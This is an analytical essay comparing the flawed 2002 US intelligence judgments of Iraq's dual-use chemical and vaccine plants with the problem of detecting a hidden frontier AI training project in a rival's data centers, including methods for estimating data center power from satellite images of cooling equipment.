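# Judging dual-use facilities: Iraq's suspected weapons sites and suspected hidden AI compute

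## What the assessor has to decide, in Iraq in 2002 and with AI compute now

A dual-use facility has both a civilian use and a weapons or other strategic use. A plant that makes industrial chemicals can often switch quickly to making chemical warfare agents, and a fermenter that grows a vaccine can also grow a biological agent. A data center with artificial intelligence (AI) chips can run a model that answers customers' questions, or it can secretly train a new one. Governments usually have to judge such facilities from outside, using indicators, which are observable signs that analysts take as evidence of hidden activity. American intelligence agencies judged Iraq's facilities this way before the invasion of March 2003 and got it badly wrong.

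A government today might face a similar task if it suspected a rival of secretly building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The rival could hide the project at a secret site or inside a known one. A false alarm could be harmful here too, especially since some strategists propose to deter such projects by threatening sabotage.

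### The 2002 Estimate and the search that followed

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies set out their joint view in *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002). It was a National Intelligence Estimate (the 2002 Estimate), the form meant for their most authoritative judgments. They judged that Iraq had resumed making mustard gas and the nerve agents sarin, cyclosarin and VX, and had probably stocked between 100 and 500 metric tons of chemical agent, much of it in the previous year. They also judged that Iraq was researching, producing and weaponizing biological agents, and had mobile facilities for making them. Most of the agencies believed that Iraq had begun rebuilding its nuclear weapons program around December 1998, when the inspectors of UNSCOM, the United Nations body for Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programs, left the country. Those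 agencies thought Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon by 2007 to 2009.

The agencies stated high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and moderate confidence in their date for a nuclear weapon. Yet in the same document they admitted that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programs. The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, dissented on the nuclear question. It thought Iraq was making at least a limited effort to keep up nuclear-related capabilities, but did not think the evidence showed a comprehensive attempt to get a weapon.

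After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team, searched Iraq for the weapons and programs. The WMD Commission, which the President had asked to explain the error, compared the agencies' claims with the team's findings in *Case Study* (2005), its chapter on Iraq. The team found no evidence that Iraq had tried to restore its capability to produce nuclear weapons after 1991. It found no biological weapons stockpiles or mobile biological plants, no substantial chemical weapons stockpiles, and no credible indications that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons after 1991. Roughly one of the agencies' main claims held up, which was that Iraq had deployed missiles that flew farther than the United Nations allowed.

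The Commission did not blame analysts for suspecting Iraq. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, hidden programs and obstructed inspectors. The agencies had also underestimated Iraq before. In November 1990 they judged that it would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, and after the Gulf War they learned that it had been much closer than almost anyone expected. The Commission objected in *Case Study* that a reasonable hypothesis had hardened into a presumption, and that the agencies never told policymakers how little evidence supported it.

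### AI compute

AI compute is the computing capacity of the specialized chips that developers use to train and run AI models. Training builds a model by processing a very large amount of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question put to a chatbot. Analysts often count compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia.

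The chips sit in racks inside data centers. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, one standard rack is a little over two meters tall, holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts. Racks in non-AI data centers commonly draw about 10 kilowatts. The AI racks produce so much heat in a small space that they need liquid cooling inside the building and large cooling equipment outside it.

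A large stock of chips can suggest frontier work, meaning work on the most capable current models, because training those models takes a rapidly growing amount of compute. Epoch AI estimates that this amount has grown about fivefold a year. xAI's Grok 4 model took about 100,000 H100-equivalents to train, and two more years of the same growth would multiply that by 25, to 2.5 million. A developer without a very large cluster cannot keep up, and such a cluster is hard to build quietly. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on arms control and AI, calls a big training run "a reasonably visible industrial event" because it needs chips, power and coordination, and can leave evidence before the model is finished.

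Frontier training needs a great deal of compute, but a site with that much compute may be using it for something else. By Epoch AI's figures, the data center planned for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at Abilene in Texas would have a capacity of about 2 × 10²¹ operations a second, and training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in all. At full capacity, the site could perform that many operations in just under three days. Real training runs fall well short of the rated speed, but even at a third of it the job would take about nine days. An outsider who knows exactly what such a site can do would still have to find out what it does during the rest of the year. Epoch AI concedes that, once a data center is built, outsiders often do not know for sure who is using the compute inside.

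### Capability, activity and purpose

An assessor who suspects that a site is part of a secret program has to decide whether the site could do the suspected work, whether it is doing that work, and what the work is for. The first question is about capability, which depends on the site's equipment, inputs and power. The second is about activity, and only evidence of what is running there can answer it. The third is about purpose, which depends on what the owner means to do with the output. A dual-use site is nearly always capable of the suspected work, because that is what dual-use means, so confirming capability tells the assessor little about activity or purpose.

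In Iraq the agencies repeatedly treated the answer to one question as the answer to another. The best-known case is a purchase of high-strength aluminum tubes. All the agencies agreed that about 25,000 centrifuges built with tubes of that size could enrich enough uranium for roughly two weapons a year. That claim concerned capability, not purpose, and INR and the Department of Energy's experts thought Iraq did not want the tubes for centrifuges. The Commission found in *Case Study* that most analysts concentrated on whether the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges and so set aside evidence that they were better suited to rockets.

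The assessment of Iraq's drones followed the same pattern. The agencies wrote in the 2002 Estimate that Iraq was developing an unmanned aircraft "probably intended to deliver biological warfare agents". The US Air Force's intelligence director disagreed, treating the aircraft's capability and its purpose as separate questions. The director held that the aircraft had an inherent capability to deliver such agents, but that its small size strongly suggested it was mainly for reconnaissance.

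In other cases, analysts treated evidence of capability as evidence of activity. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) summarizes the Senate Intelligence Committee's July 2004 review of the agencies' work. The committee found that reports on dried biological agents, which are easier to handle and spread than liquid ones, showed only that Iraq had or wanted dual-use equipment that could make them. Intelligence on nuclear scientists showed that Iraq had kept them trained and in posts that preserved their skills, but not that their activity had recently increased. The committee accepted that an analyst could reasonably infer from purchases of dual-use materials and gaps in Iraq's accounts of its old stockpiles that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but it found this evidence too weak to state flatly that Iraq "has" them. PBS (2004) reported that Senator Pat Roberts, the committee's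 chairman, blamed "group think" for leading the agencies to treat ambiguous evidence, including dual-use purchases, as conclusive.

Analysts had separated capability from activity better a few years earlier. In October 1997 a joint committee on atomic intelligence estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years, with some foreign help, to produce the material for a bomb. The committee added that there was no firm evidence that Iraq had started, and that nobody could be certain whether the starting point lay in the past or the future. This estimate was awkward for policymakers but accurate, because it gave a figure for capability and left activity open. The Abilene arithmetic similarly shows how long a training run would take, but not whether one has begun.

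Purpose is harder to determine for AI than it was for Iraq. United Nations resolutions forbade Iraq to make chemical or biological weapons, so a batch of sarin would have been a violation whatever the regime planned to do with it. No comparable rule forbids a large training run. A company training a better commercial model may be moving toward AGI in the same run, so there may be no separate "weapons use" to look for. An assessor asked whether a rival "is building AGI" should first ask for a question that evidence could answer.

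Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set quantity of computation on covered chips. An undeclared run above that line would be a breach. The monitor would have to establish only the amount of computation a run used, not its purpose. However, the line is arbitrary and will become outdated. The agreement also depends on both countries preferring shared warning to surprise, which a country that expected a decisive lead would not.

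### What a rival could hide

In AI, what is hidden can be a site, the use of a known site, or the capability of an unreleased model. Iraq offers good parallels for the first two. The mobile biological plants were thought to be hidden sites that could evade detection by moving. The chemical program was thought to be a hidden use of known plants, with production "hidden within Iraq's legitimate chemical industry", as the agencies wrote.

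Hiding a very large AI site looks difficult. Epoch AI says that the cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where satellites can see it, and that construction involves thousands of people from many organizations. Abilene had around 3,000 workers on site in July 2025. Epoch AI therefore calls the common comparison with the Manhattan Project, the secret program that built the first atomic bomb, somewhat inapt. The argument applies to sites that draw around a gigawatt, roughly Seattle's average use. It is weaker for a rival that splits one training run among several smaller sites, which is called decentralized training. Epoch AI's best guess was that companies would keep training in single locations for the following two years, because the largest sites were growing fast enough. That forecast concerns firms choosing what is cheap and reliable, and a government trying to hide its training would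 weigh the options differently.

A known site with an undisclosed use is a more natural worry than a hidden site. The owner has to hide only what the chips are doing, which outsiders usually do not know anyway, and does not have to hide the building, the power line or the chips themselves.

The unreleased model has no close match in Iraq. Analysts argued over whether Saddam Hussein had sarin and how many tons of it, but they already knew what sarin does. People may know that a new model exists without knowing what it can do, and even the developer has to test it to find out. The agencies came closest to this problem when they judged the quality of Iraq's weapons. They thought that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents and had probably improved the storage life of VX. But somebody still has to produce, store and deliver an improved agent, whereas a trained model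 is a set of numbers that its owner can copy. Daley notes that if monitors detect a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, what they learn comes too late to serve as a warning.

Compute is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. More efficient methods can produce a more capable model from the same amount of training. A reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, can also gain new capabilities without a new training run if developers let it use more computation on each problem. Daley therefore treats training compute as a workable warning indicator for the near term, not as a measure of capability. An assessor could describe every data center in a rival country correctly and still misjudge what the best model in them can do.

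### Why some dual-use technologies are harder to judge

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe asked why states agree to limit some dual-use technologies but not others. They scored 24 weapons technologies, from airships to torpedoes, on two dimensions.

The first dimension, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell a military application from a civilian one. It is judged by four attributes: the technology's physical properties, how it is developed and produced, how it is deployed, and how fast a civilian version converts to a military one. The second dimension, integration, is how widely the technology is used in the armed forces and in the civilian economy, which are scored separately. It depends on the range of uses and the cost of each additional unit.

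When distinguishability is low, monitors need more information because they can't tell what a building is for from outside. High integration makes it riskier for the host to provide that information, because an inspector who comes to check one thing also sees much else, including trade secrets and unrelated military work. When both conditions hold, monitors need to get inside, but hosts have strong reasons to keep them out.

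Distinguishability was low in Germany after the First World War. The victors' inspectors had to tell general-use machinery from weapons machinery across some 7,000 factories, and much of it could do either job. One firm, Rhein-Metall, produced artillery under the guise of railway development. The inspectors resorted to repeated surprise visits, which Germany had to tolerate because it had lost the war.

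Chemical plants, vaccine plants and computing hardware come out as follows in Vaynman and Volpe's scoring.

| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals, 1850–2020 | Low | Low (military), high (civilian) | A ban with intrusive inspections |
| Biotechnology, including vaccine production, 1953–2020 | Low | Low (military), high (civilian) | A ban without verification |
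| Semiconductors and high-performance computers | Low | High (one overall score) | No limits |

Sarin and ethylene glycol, a common industrial compound, are both clear, colorless, odorless liquids. It may be impossible to tell from outside a multipurpose chemical plant which kind of product it is making, though a sample can settle the question. Biological work is more ambiguous, because the same agent can be used in medical research, defense against disease or a weapon, and ordinary pharmaceutical plants have the same equipment.

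Chemicals and biotechnology get identical scores, yet states accepted inspections for chemicals and not for biotechnology. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to differences between the industries. By the 1990s chemical manufacture was mature, domestic regulators already visited the plants, and few secrets remained that would help a competitor. Biotechnology firms had discoveries to protect and fought hard against inspections. The explanation is plausible, but it means the scores alone do not predict whether states will accept inspections, so an assessor should also ask how much firms in an industry still have to hide from competitors.

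The scores for computing hardware deserve less weight than the others. Vaynman and Volpe left chips and computers out of their main dataset because these are components and means of production rather than weapons. They coded them quickly, to illustrate the effect of excluding them. They also warned that including such cases would overstate the effect of technology, since states had seen little benefit in limiting these items.

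Daley looks at frontier clusters in particular and places them differently. His two clear cases are missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognize, and, at the other end, biotechnology. He writes that frontier compute "sits uneasily between the cases". A cluster of thousands of advanced chips is a physical installation that consumes power, needs cooling and depends on a concentrated supply chain, but the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs.

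The two placements are compatible because they concern different tasks. Compute belongs near the silo when the observer has to tell a large AI data center from other buildings, which is fairly easy. Telling a secret training run from a commercial one inside the data center is hard, so for that task compute belongs near the fermenter. Published successes in locating data centers from satellite images are evidence only about the first task.

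Inspecting AI compute may expose more sensitive information than inspecting either kind of Iraqi plant. Chemical and biological weapons belonged to small, separate units, so a visit to a civilian factory revealed little about the rest of the armed forces. A monitor who examined chip inventories, network traffic and workloads could learn how fast a state can mobilize its compute, where the bottlenecks are, which sites support national security work, and how a leading laboratory organizes its most valuable process. Inspectors came to Iraq, as to Germany before it, after the country had lost a war, but a rival with frontier compute is undefeated and can refuse access for reasons unrelated to a hidden project.

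## Comparing a facility with civilian need: chlorine, vaccines and data centers

Nearly every dual-use site could do the suspected work, so assessors need another way to judge what its owner wants it for. They often estimate how much of the product civilians need and check whether the country can already get more than that. If it can, an extra plant needs an explanation, and a weapons program is one possibility.

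A country's surplus is what its plants reliably produce plus what it imports, minus what its civilians use. All three figures are estimates, and an error in any of them can make a surplus appear where none exists. For example, a country that uses 60 tons of a chemical a day, imports none, and has plants rated at 100 tons a day appears to have 40 tons to spare, so a new plant looks suspicious. But if the old plants are so worn that they run at half their rating, the country is 10 tons short, and the new plant is an ordinary attempt to fill the gap.

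Even a real surplus may have nothing to do with the suspected program. The owner may export it, keep it for emergencies or have built too much, or the armed forces may want it for something else. Iraq's capacity to make nitric acid tripled between 1998 and 2003, according to the Iraq Survey Group's final report (Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence, 2004). Corrosion at one nitric acid plant had held up munitions production, so some of the added capacity was probably for the army and had no link to chemical weapons.

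### The Fallujah II chlorine and phenol plants

Fallujah II was one of several chemical sites near Fallujah that belonged to Tariq, a state enterprise. Iraq built the site's chlorine and phenol plants in the 1980s specifically to make precursors, the starting chemicals for weapons agents. Bombing heavily damaged both plants in the 1991 Gulf War. During the 1990s Iraq told United Nations inspectors that it was rebuilding them for civilian production. That was plausible, since chlorine disinfects water and phenol goes into resins and pesticides. Both were running again by March 2000.

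In the 2002 Estimate, the American agencies gave several reasons for suspecting Fallujah II. Iraq had modified the phenol plant there after the inspectors left in 1998, and some of the managers had worked in the old weapons program. Staff had also buried equipment, which the CIA took as a way of hiding it until they could dig it up. The agencies also judged that civilians had enough chlorine without Fallujah II, because Iraq had three other chlorine plants and could import chlorine with United Nations approval.

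The evidence for this judgment was mostly about water treatment. The agencies had information on chlorine stocks at Iraq's water treatment plants. They also knew that one of the three other chlorine plants was producing 25 tons a day at the end of 2000, which CIA analysts said was more than the country needed to treat its water. But factories use chlorine too, so an estimate of civilian need that covers only water treatment will be too low.

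After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group instead found a country-wide chlorine shortage, according to the Special Advisor to the DCI. The shortage had held back production of the plastic PVC at a plant in Az Zubayr. Many chemical plants, including chlorine plants, were running at less than half their capacity because of technical problems and poor maintenance. The plants that still made chlorine had corroded condensers and could produce it only dissolved in water. Iraq therefore imported chlorine gas from China, with United Nations permission, for its chemical and sewage treatment industries.

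Fallujah II was in poor condition. It had made chlorine from 1993 to 1996 and only sporadically after that. An Indian engineering firm began repairing the production lines in 1999, but one of the membranes the process depends on was second-hand and perforated easily. The phenol plant's temperature controls had been broken for years. The site could not supply local markets, and its director said that chlorine production had stopped months before the war. The director had an obvious reason to play down what the plant could do, but the account has independent support, because a large resin factory north of Baghdad was importing phenol from South Africa instead of buying it from Tariq.

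The agencies treated Iraq's chlorine imports as a sign that it did not need another domestic plant. That inference could be wrong, because a country may also import a product when its own plants keep breaking down, and the imports then indicate unmet need. To tell the two cases apart, the agencies would have had to know how much chlorine the domestic plants actually produced and whether customers were getting what they needed.

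The shortage found after the war disproved the agencies' claim that Iraq had more chlorine than its civilians could use, but it does not rule out diversion to weapons. The Survey Group described the industry on the eve of the war, more than two years after the 25-ton figure, and conditions may have worsened in between. Diversion is also possible during a shortage, because a government can take chlorine from civilians who need it. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* therefore goes too far in concluding from the Survey Group's findings that the added chlorine capacity could not have gone to weapons. One method of making mustard gas, which Iraq had declared to the United Nations as experimental, starts from ethylene and chlorine in water, the form of chlorine that Iraq could still produce. The Special Advisor to the DCI thought that Iraq could probably have made large quantities of mustard gas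 within three to six months.

### What "primarily" claimed

The agencies generalized from evidence on suspect plants, particularly Fallujah II, to the whole industry. They judged that Iraq was expanding its chemical industry "primarily" to support chemical weapons production. To support that claim, they needed evidence that weapons accounted for most of the expansion, or at least that Iraq would not have undertaken most of it otherwise, but none of their reporting showed either.

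Analysts later told Senate investigators that the word "primarily" did not reflect their views. A CIA analyst said that the weapons program had benefited from the rebuilding but was not the reason for it. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, had proposed deleting the word at the meeting where the agencies agreed on the text. The agency argued that it was hard to tell how much of the industry served chemical weapons and how much served everything else, including civilian production and conventional arms. It lost the argument and decided that the point was not important enough for a dissenting footnote.

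The word mattered more than the agency thought. It would lead a reader to conclude that Iraq was expanding its chemical industry mainly to support weapons production, with civilian needs second, whereas the sentence without it would have allowed weapons to be one purpose among several. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Postwar Findings about Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006) compares this judgment with the Iraq Survey Group's findings. The group found that the industry had an inherent ability to make mustard gas, but it found no production units that Iraq had set up to make chemical agents or their key precursors.

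Iraq's factories were also hard to judge by commercial need because the government was willing to make things that nobody could justify commercially. A state committee drew up a list of 1,000 chemicals that Iraq should learn to produce for itself. According to the Special Advisor to the DCI, one official proposed a related project partly because he had many skilled chemists with little to do. Officials said they wanted chemicals that sanctions kept out, but sanctions restricted few of the hundreds they listed. One state company was ready to start producing a compound known as DCC even though nobody had worked out whether there was any economic benefit.

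DCC can also stabilize the nerve agent VX, and two other chemicals on the list were ingredients in one of the VX production methods Iraq had studied. The Survey Group called Iraq's interest in the three suspicious but could not determine whether Iraq meant the wider scheme to support chemical weapons. It found no evidence that any of the projects reached commercial production. An assessor should therefore give some weight to the combination of chemicals, but much less to the lack of a business case, since Iraq funded a great deal of work without one.

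### The site's past and its staff

The agencies were right to watch Fallujah II because it had been a weapons plant, and such a site may still have suitable buildings and equipment, and people who know how to use them. But that history dated from before the bombing, and it would have been the same whether the site returned to weapons work after 1991 or became an ordinary chlorine plant. Treating it as proof of current weapons work was a separate error from misjudging how much chlorine Iraq needed, although the two errors reinforced each other. Analysts who already believed that Fallujah II was a weapons plant had less reason to ask who else might want its chlorine.

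The agencies made a related error about the staff at Fallujah II. They had reports that several people from the old chemical weapons program worked there in 2000 and 2001. One report added that there was no indication they were doing weapons research at the plant, but in the 2002 Estimate the agencies still counted the presence of such people in its management as a sign of weapons work.

Tariq had employed many former weapons scientists and engineers, especially in its upper management. The Special Advisor to the DCI listed several of them, including the head of the chlorine factory, who had been a chemical engineer in the old weapons organization, and the commercial director, who had run that organization's station for filling munitions. Tariq had once been subordinate to the organization, so it is not surprising that its people stayed on. Iraq also had a limited number of experienced chemical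 engineers, and the weapons program had employed many of them, so a civilian chemical plant would probably have hired some of the same people.

To learn anything from the staffing at Fallujah II, the agencies would have had to compare it with other chemical plants and ask whether it had more weapons veterans than its size and history would explain. They could also have looked at what those veterans were doing. A former director of Tariq, himself a veteran of the program, had told researchers to avoid making organophosphorus compounds, the chemical family that includes nerve agents, because that might cause trouble with the United Nations. This account comes from Tariq's own scientists, who had reason to present themselves as innocent.

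The skills of Tariq's scientists were still relevant to what Iraq could do in the future. The head of Iraq's military industries told the Survey Group that Saddam Hussein asked in 2001 or 2002 how long it would take to build a chemical weapons production line, and that a team including Tariq scientists was given the question. The Survey Group suspected that the official was confusing this with a different inquiry in 1997. Tariq's scientists also did some defensive research. In 2002, on a presidential order, they made 1,000 liters of harmless or less harmful substitutes for chemical agents, and they may have made VX in gram quantities to test detectors. This suggests that Iraq had kept some of its expertise, but it isn't evidence that the chlorine and phenol plants were supplying a weapons program. The Survey Group found no information that anyone had diverted the plants' chlorine to one.

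Secrecy at the site is also a poor guide to its purpose. Documents that the Survey Group recovered show that Tariq, staff of the military industries and an Iraqi intelligence representative formed a committee to conceal imports for the repair of the chlorine plant. Under sanctions, Iraq had a motive to hide imports for civilian repairs as well, and the repaired plant sold chlorine and purification compounds for treating water. To an outsider, the concealment would still have looked like proof of a weapons program.

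### Amiriyah and Dawrah

The agencies used the same method on two vaccine plants. Iraq had kept biological cultures and equipment at the Amiriyah Serum and Vaccine Institute around the time of the Gulf War. By 2002 it had added storage space there, and the agencies thought the new capacity greatly exceeded Iraq's legitimate medical needs.

That judgment required an estimate of the most vaccine Iraq would have to store at any one time. A country that vaccinates children steadily through the year can take deliveries in small batches. A mass campaign may vaccinate millions of children within a few days, so the doses have to be in the country and at the right temperature before it begins. Suppose routine programs use 12 million doses a year and supplies arrive monthly. A store for about a million doses is enough. If the government adds a campaign that needs four million doses at once, the country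 needs a much larger store, which will be mostly empty for the rest of the year.

Nobody in the American agencies had analyzed how mass vaccination campaigns affected Iraq's need for storage. The agencies compared the new space with ordinary use, although it might have been meant for peak use during those campaigns. The space may still have been larger than necessary, but they had no basis for saying so with confidence.

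The plant at Dawrah (also spelled Al Dora) made vaccine against foot-and-mouth disease, a contagious viral infection of cattle, sheep and other hoofed animals. Its past was more serious than Amiriyah's because Iraq had made botulinum toxin there before the Gulf War. UNMOVIC's *Compendium* gives the plant a separate chapter in its volume on Iraq's biological weapons program. In 2001 Iraq announced that it would renovate Dawrah, without United Nations approval, to make vaccine against an outbreak. The agencies suspected a pretext, arguing that Iraq could easily import all the vaccine it needed through the United Nations.

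They left out two facts that made Iraq's explanation more believable. A real outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease had increased the need for vaccine, while other parties had blocked some of Iraq's attempts to import it. A government in that position could be expected to want to repair its own vaccine plant.

The two omissions were worse than the mistake about chlorine. Measuring Iraq's whole chlorine market from outside would have been difficult, but checking whether there was an outbreak and whether vaccine shipments were getting through was a much smaller task. The agencies also treated imports allowed under sanctions rules as if they had arrived. Policymakers who read the 2002 Estimate could not tell that the argument depended on this assumption.

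The agencies typically left out the ordinary explanation when they assessed fixed biological sites. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that all the activity reported at such sites could have been legitimate. It thought the agencies were right to raise a concern but should have told readers it was "equally possible" that the work had nothing to do with weapons. This is a fair criticism of their certainty, but "equally" overstates the case for the ordinary explanation. Two explanations can both fit the evidence without being equally likely, and their likelihood depends partly on how often such plants hide weapons work.

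After the war, the Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had worked specifically on biological weapons after 1996, when inspectors supervised the destruction of its main production plant. Iraq put more money and effort into biotechnology and genetic engineering between 1998 and 2003, but the Survey Group found nothing in that work likely to contribute directly to biological weapons. It judged that Iraq could have restarted an elementary program within weeks or months of deciding to, but found no sign that Iraq was trying to do so.

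### Castor oil at Habbaniyah

Tariq also made castor oil at a site known as both Habbaniyah I and Fallujah III. Castor beans contain the poison ricin, which remains in the mash after the oil is removed, so any castor oil plant produces material from which someone could extract ricin. The agencies worried that Iraq was extracting it at this site.

The Special Advisor to the DCI found no indication that anyone had processed the mash further or moved it off the site. Tariq officials said that they had burned it in pits, as the inspectors' rules required. They said production ended in 2002 because the price of beans had risen from 60,000 to 400,000 dinars a ton and customers were losing interest. Two possible buyers turned the oil down because Tariq extracted it with a solvent, which made it unfit for medicines.

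An owner who wanted ricin might have kept the plant open at a loss, since the mash would have been worth more to him than the oil. The closure is therefore evidence against a ricin program, which the equipment alone could not provide. The evidence is weak, because a plant can make enough poison for a small program and then close, and because most of the details come from the company itself.

### Civilian demand for AI compute

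For data centers, the equivalent step is to estimate how much AI compute a country's companies, public services and researchers will use, and then check whether its data centers provide more. This is harder than estimating demand for chlorine, which has practical limits. An analyst can work out roughly how much chlorine a city needs to treat its water and how much a plastics factory consumes. Demand for AI compute has no comparable limit, because people find new uses for it when it becomes cheaper, and developers also use it to train models for products that do not exist yet.

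Forecasts differ widely as a result. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* estimated that American data centers of all kinds used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023 and would use between 325 and 580 in 2028. The gap between the low and high forecasts is 255 terawatt-hours, about as much as 29 sites would use if each drew a gigawatt all year. A secret project at a single site would be much smaller than this uncertainty. An assessor who relied on the low forecast could call 29 very large sites unnecessary when the high forecast would account for all of them.

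Estimates vary more the further ahead they look. *Energy and AI* (2025), a report by the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, gives several scenarios for how much electricity the world's data centers will use in 2035, ranging from about 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours. These forecasts are already old for this industry, and newer ones may be higher or lower. Still, the spread shows how widely people can honestly disagree about how much capacity is too much.

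Electricity use is also only a stand-in for customer demand, because it reflects how much operators build and run. Forecasters often work from the number of chips that manufacturers ship. If some of those chips go to a hidden project, the forecast counts that project as normal use, and comparing a country's data centers with the forecast becomes partly circular. The agencies' chlorine estimate made ordinary use look too small, whereas this mistake would make it look too large and could hide a real project.

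Planned capacity is even less reliable. A company has to choose a data center's size years before it opens, based on how fast it expects its work to grow. Epoch AI's estimate that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year implies 25-fold growth over two years, while an analyst who expected it to double each year would allow for only fourfold growth. A site that was the right size for a future training run under the first forecast would look about six times too large under the second. That gap would come from the forecasts, so it would not show whether the site had a secret purpose. Developers may also cancel projects or leave them half-built, so adding up announcements overstates the capacity a country will have.

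### Idle data centers in China

China is a useful test of the method because it appears to have built far more computing capacity than its market could use. *China built hundreds of AI data centers to catch the AI boom* (Caiwei Chen, MIT Technology Review, March 2025) reports that developers announced more than 500 data center projects in 2023 and 2024, and that at least 150 new centers were running by the end of 2024. Chinese news outlets reported that up to 80 percent of the new capacity was unused.

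The explanations were mostly commercial and political. Local governments had promoted data centers to restore growth, and many of the investors had little experience with AI. Some centers were in remote places with cheap electricity, which suits large training runs, but customers increasingly wanted nearby centers where they could run finished models with little delay. The 80 percent figure is uncertain. It came from press reports, and "unused" can mean either that nobody has rented the chips or that the chips are not running. Demand may also have changed considerably since.

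Even with that caution, the Chinese case shows why "more capacity than the market needs" is a weak sign of a hidden project. Suppose one of 150 new centers hides a secret project, and 100 of them, including that one, have more capacity than their customers need. Checking for surplus capacity would cut the list from 150 sites to 100, 99 of them false alarms. The sign would be stronger in a country where companies rarely overbuilt. It is least useful where officials reward construction for its own sake, much as Iraq's officials backed chemicals with no established market.

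Idle data centers do not clear a country of suspicion either. A government could use a supposedly idle center for a hidden project, and the general glut would help it explain why it had so many chips. But many small centers with older chips would be a poor substitute for one large modern cluster, so an assessor should not count all the idle capacity as available for a frontier training run.

What an owner does with spare capacity may be more informative than the fact that it exists. A company that has built too much has every reason to rent out the excess, even at a low price. If a center appears busy while its owner refuses customers and no known developer is using it, overbuilding no longer explains the owner's behavior, although a private company training its next model in secret from competitors might behave the same way. The assessor needs evidence such as power use to tell whether the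 center is busy.

Of the errors made in Iraq, the poor estimate of civilian need applies most directly to AI data centers, and it would probably be larger for compute than it was for chlorine. A site's past should mislead assessors less often, because most large AI data centers are too new to have a weapons history, and their owners replace the chips every few years, so even an old site can have entirely new capabilities. Assessors could repeat the error about staff in a different form. People who know how to train the largest models are scarce, and they move between companies, universities and government laboratories. If a data center's owner hires someone from a military AI program, that shows that the owner wants a skilled researcher, as nearly every AI company does.

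## Estimating a data center's size and use from outside

An assessor has to know a data center's size to compare it with civilian demand. Owners sometimes publish a figure, but a government that suspects a hidden project can't rely on that, so it can look at the outdoor cooling equipment instead. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the size of the cooling equipment gives a rough measure of the computing inside.

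Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group uses this approach to build a public database of AI data centers. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, said the group often has little other information about a site's power. The group can then use its power estimate to estimate the site's compute and building cost.

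### Finding a site

Analysts usually have a lead before they search for a data center. Epoch AI learns of sites from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, then looks for them in satellite images. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognized the site because its buildings matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

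A large AI data center usually has cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects it to the grid. Warehouses and factories may have one of these features but rarely all of them. The signs vary between countries. In China, for instance, the substation is often inside a building.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research organization, tested satellite images on one data center in the United Arab Emirates and one in Tennessee. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that images are good for following construction at a known site but poorly suited to finding unknown ones. Even a very large data center may look ordinary, and smaller ones may occupy existing buildings. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse.

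Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute in December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites it lists are in the United States, where many local governments put building and air quality permits online. A site's absence from the database is therefore very weak evidence that the site does not exist, especially in a country that publishes little.

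*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining satellite and infrared images with inspections of suspect sites, but warns that underwater or otherwise hidden sites could still escape detection. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to relying on spotting secret data centers. Both recommendations are sensible because the methods below can only measure a site that someone has already found.

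### From cooling units to chips

The analyst begins by identifying the type of cooling and counting the units. An air-cooled chiller is usually a box with many small fans on top. A cooling tower, which removes heat by evaporating water, has fewer, much larger fans. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and can now use a unit's type, floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans to estimate how much heat it removes.

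Mistaking one type of cooling equipment for another can make the estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Some buildings have no cooling equipment that a satellite could pick out. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet one such data center can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips.

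Multiplying the capacity of one unit by the number of units gives the cooling capacity of the site. Epoch AI then makes two conversions:

equipment power = cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = equipment power × peak overhead

Equipment power is what the servers and network hardware can draw. The cooling overhead accounts for the heat from lights and power supplies, which the cooling system also has to remove. Facility power includes the electricity used for cooling. Epoch AI normally sets the peak overhead at 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and at 1.4 for other owners.

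An assessor may also learn the facility power directly, for instance from the size of a grid connection, and can divide it by about 1.3 to get equipment power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives that as the typical ratio. The 96 sites that Epoch AI listed in late 2026 had about the same ratio, with 19.6 gigawatts of facility power and 15.1 gigawatts of equipment power.

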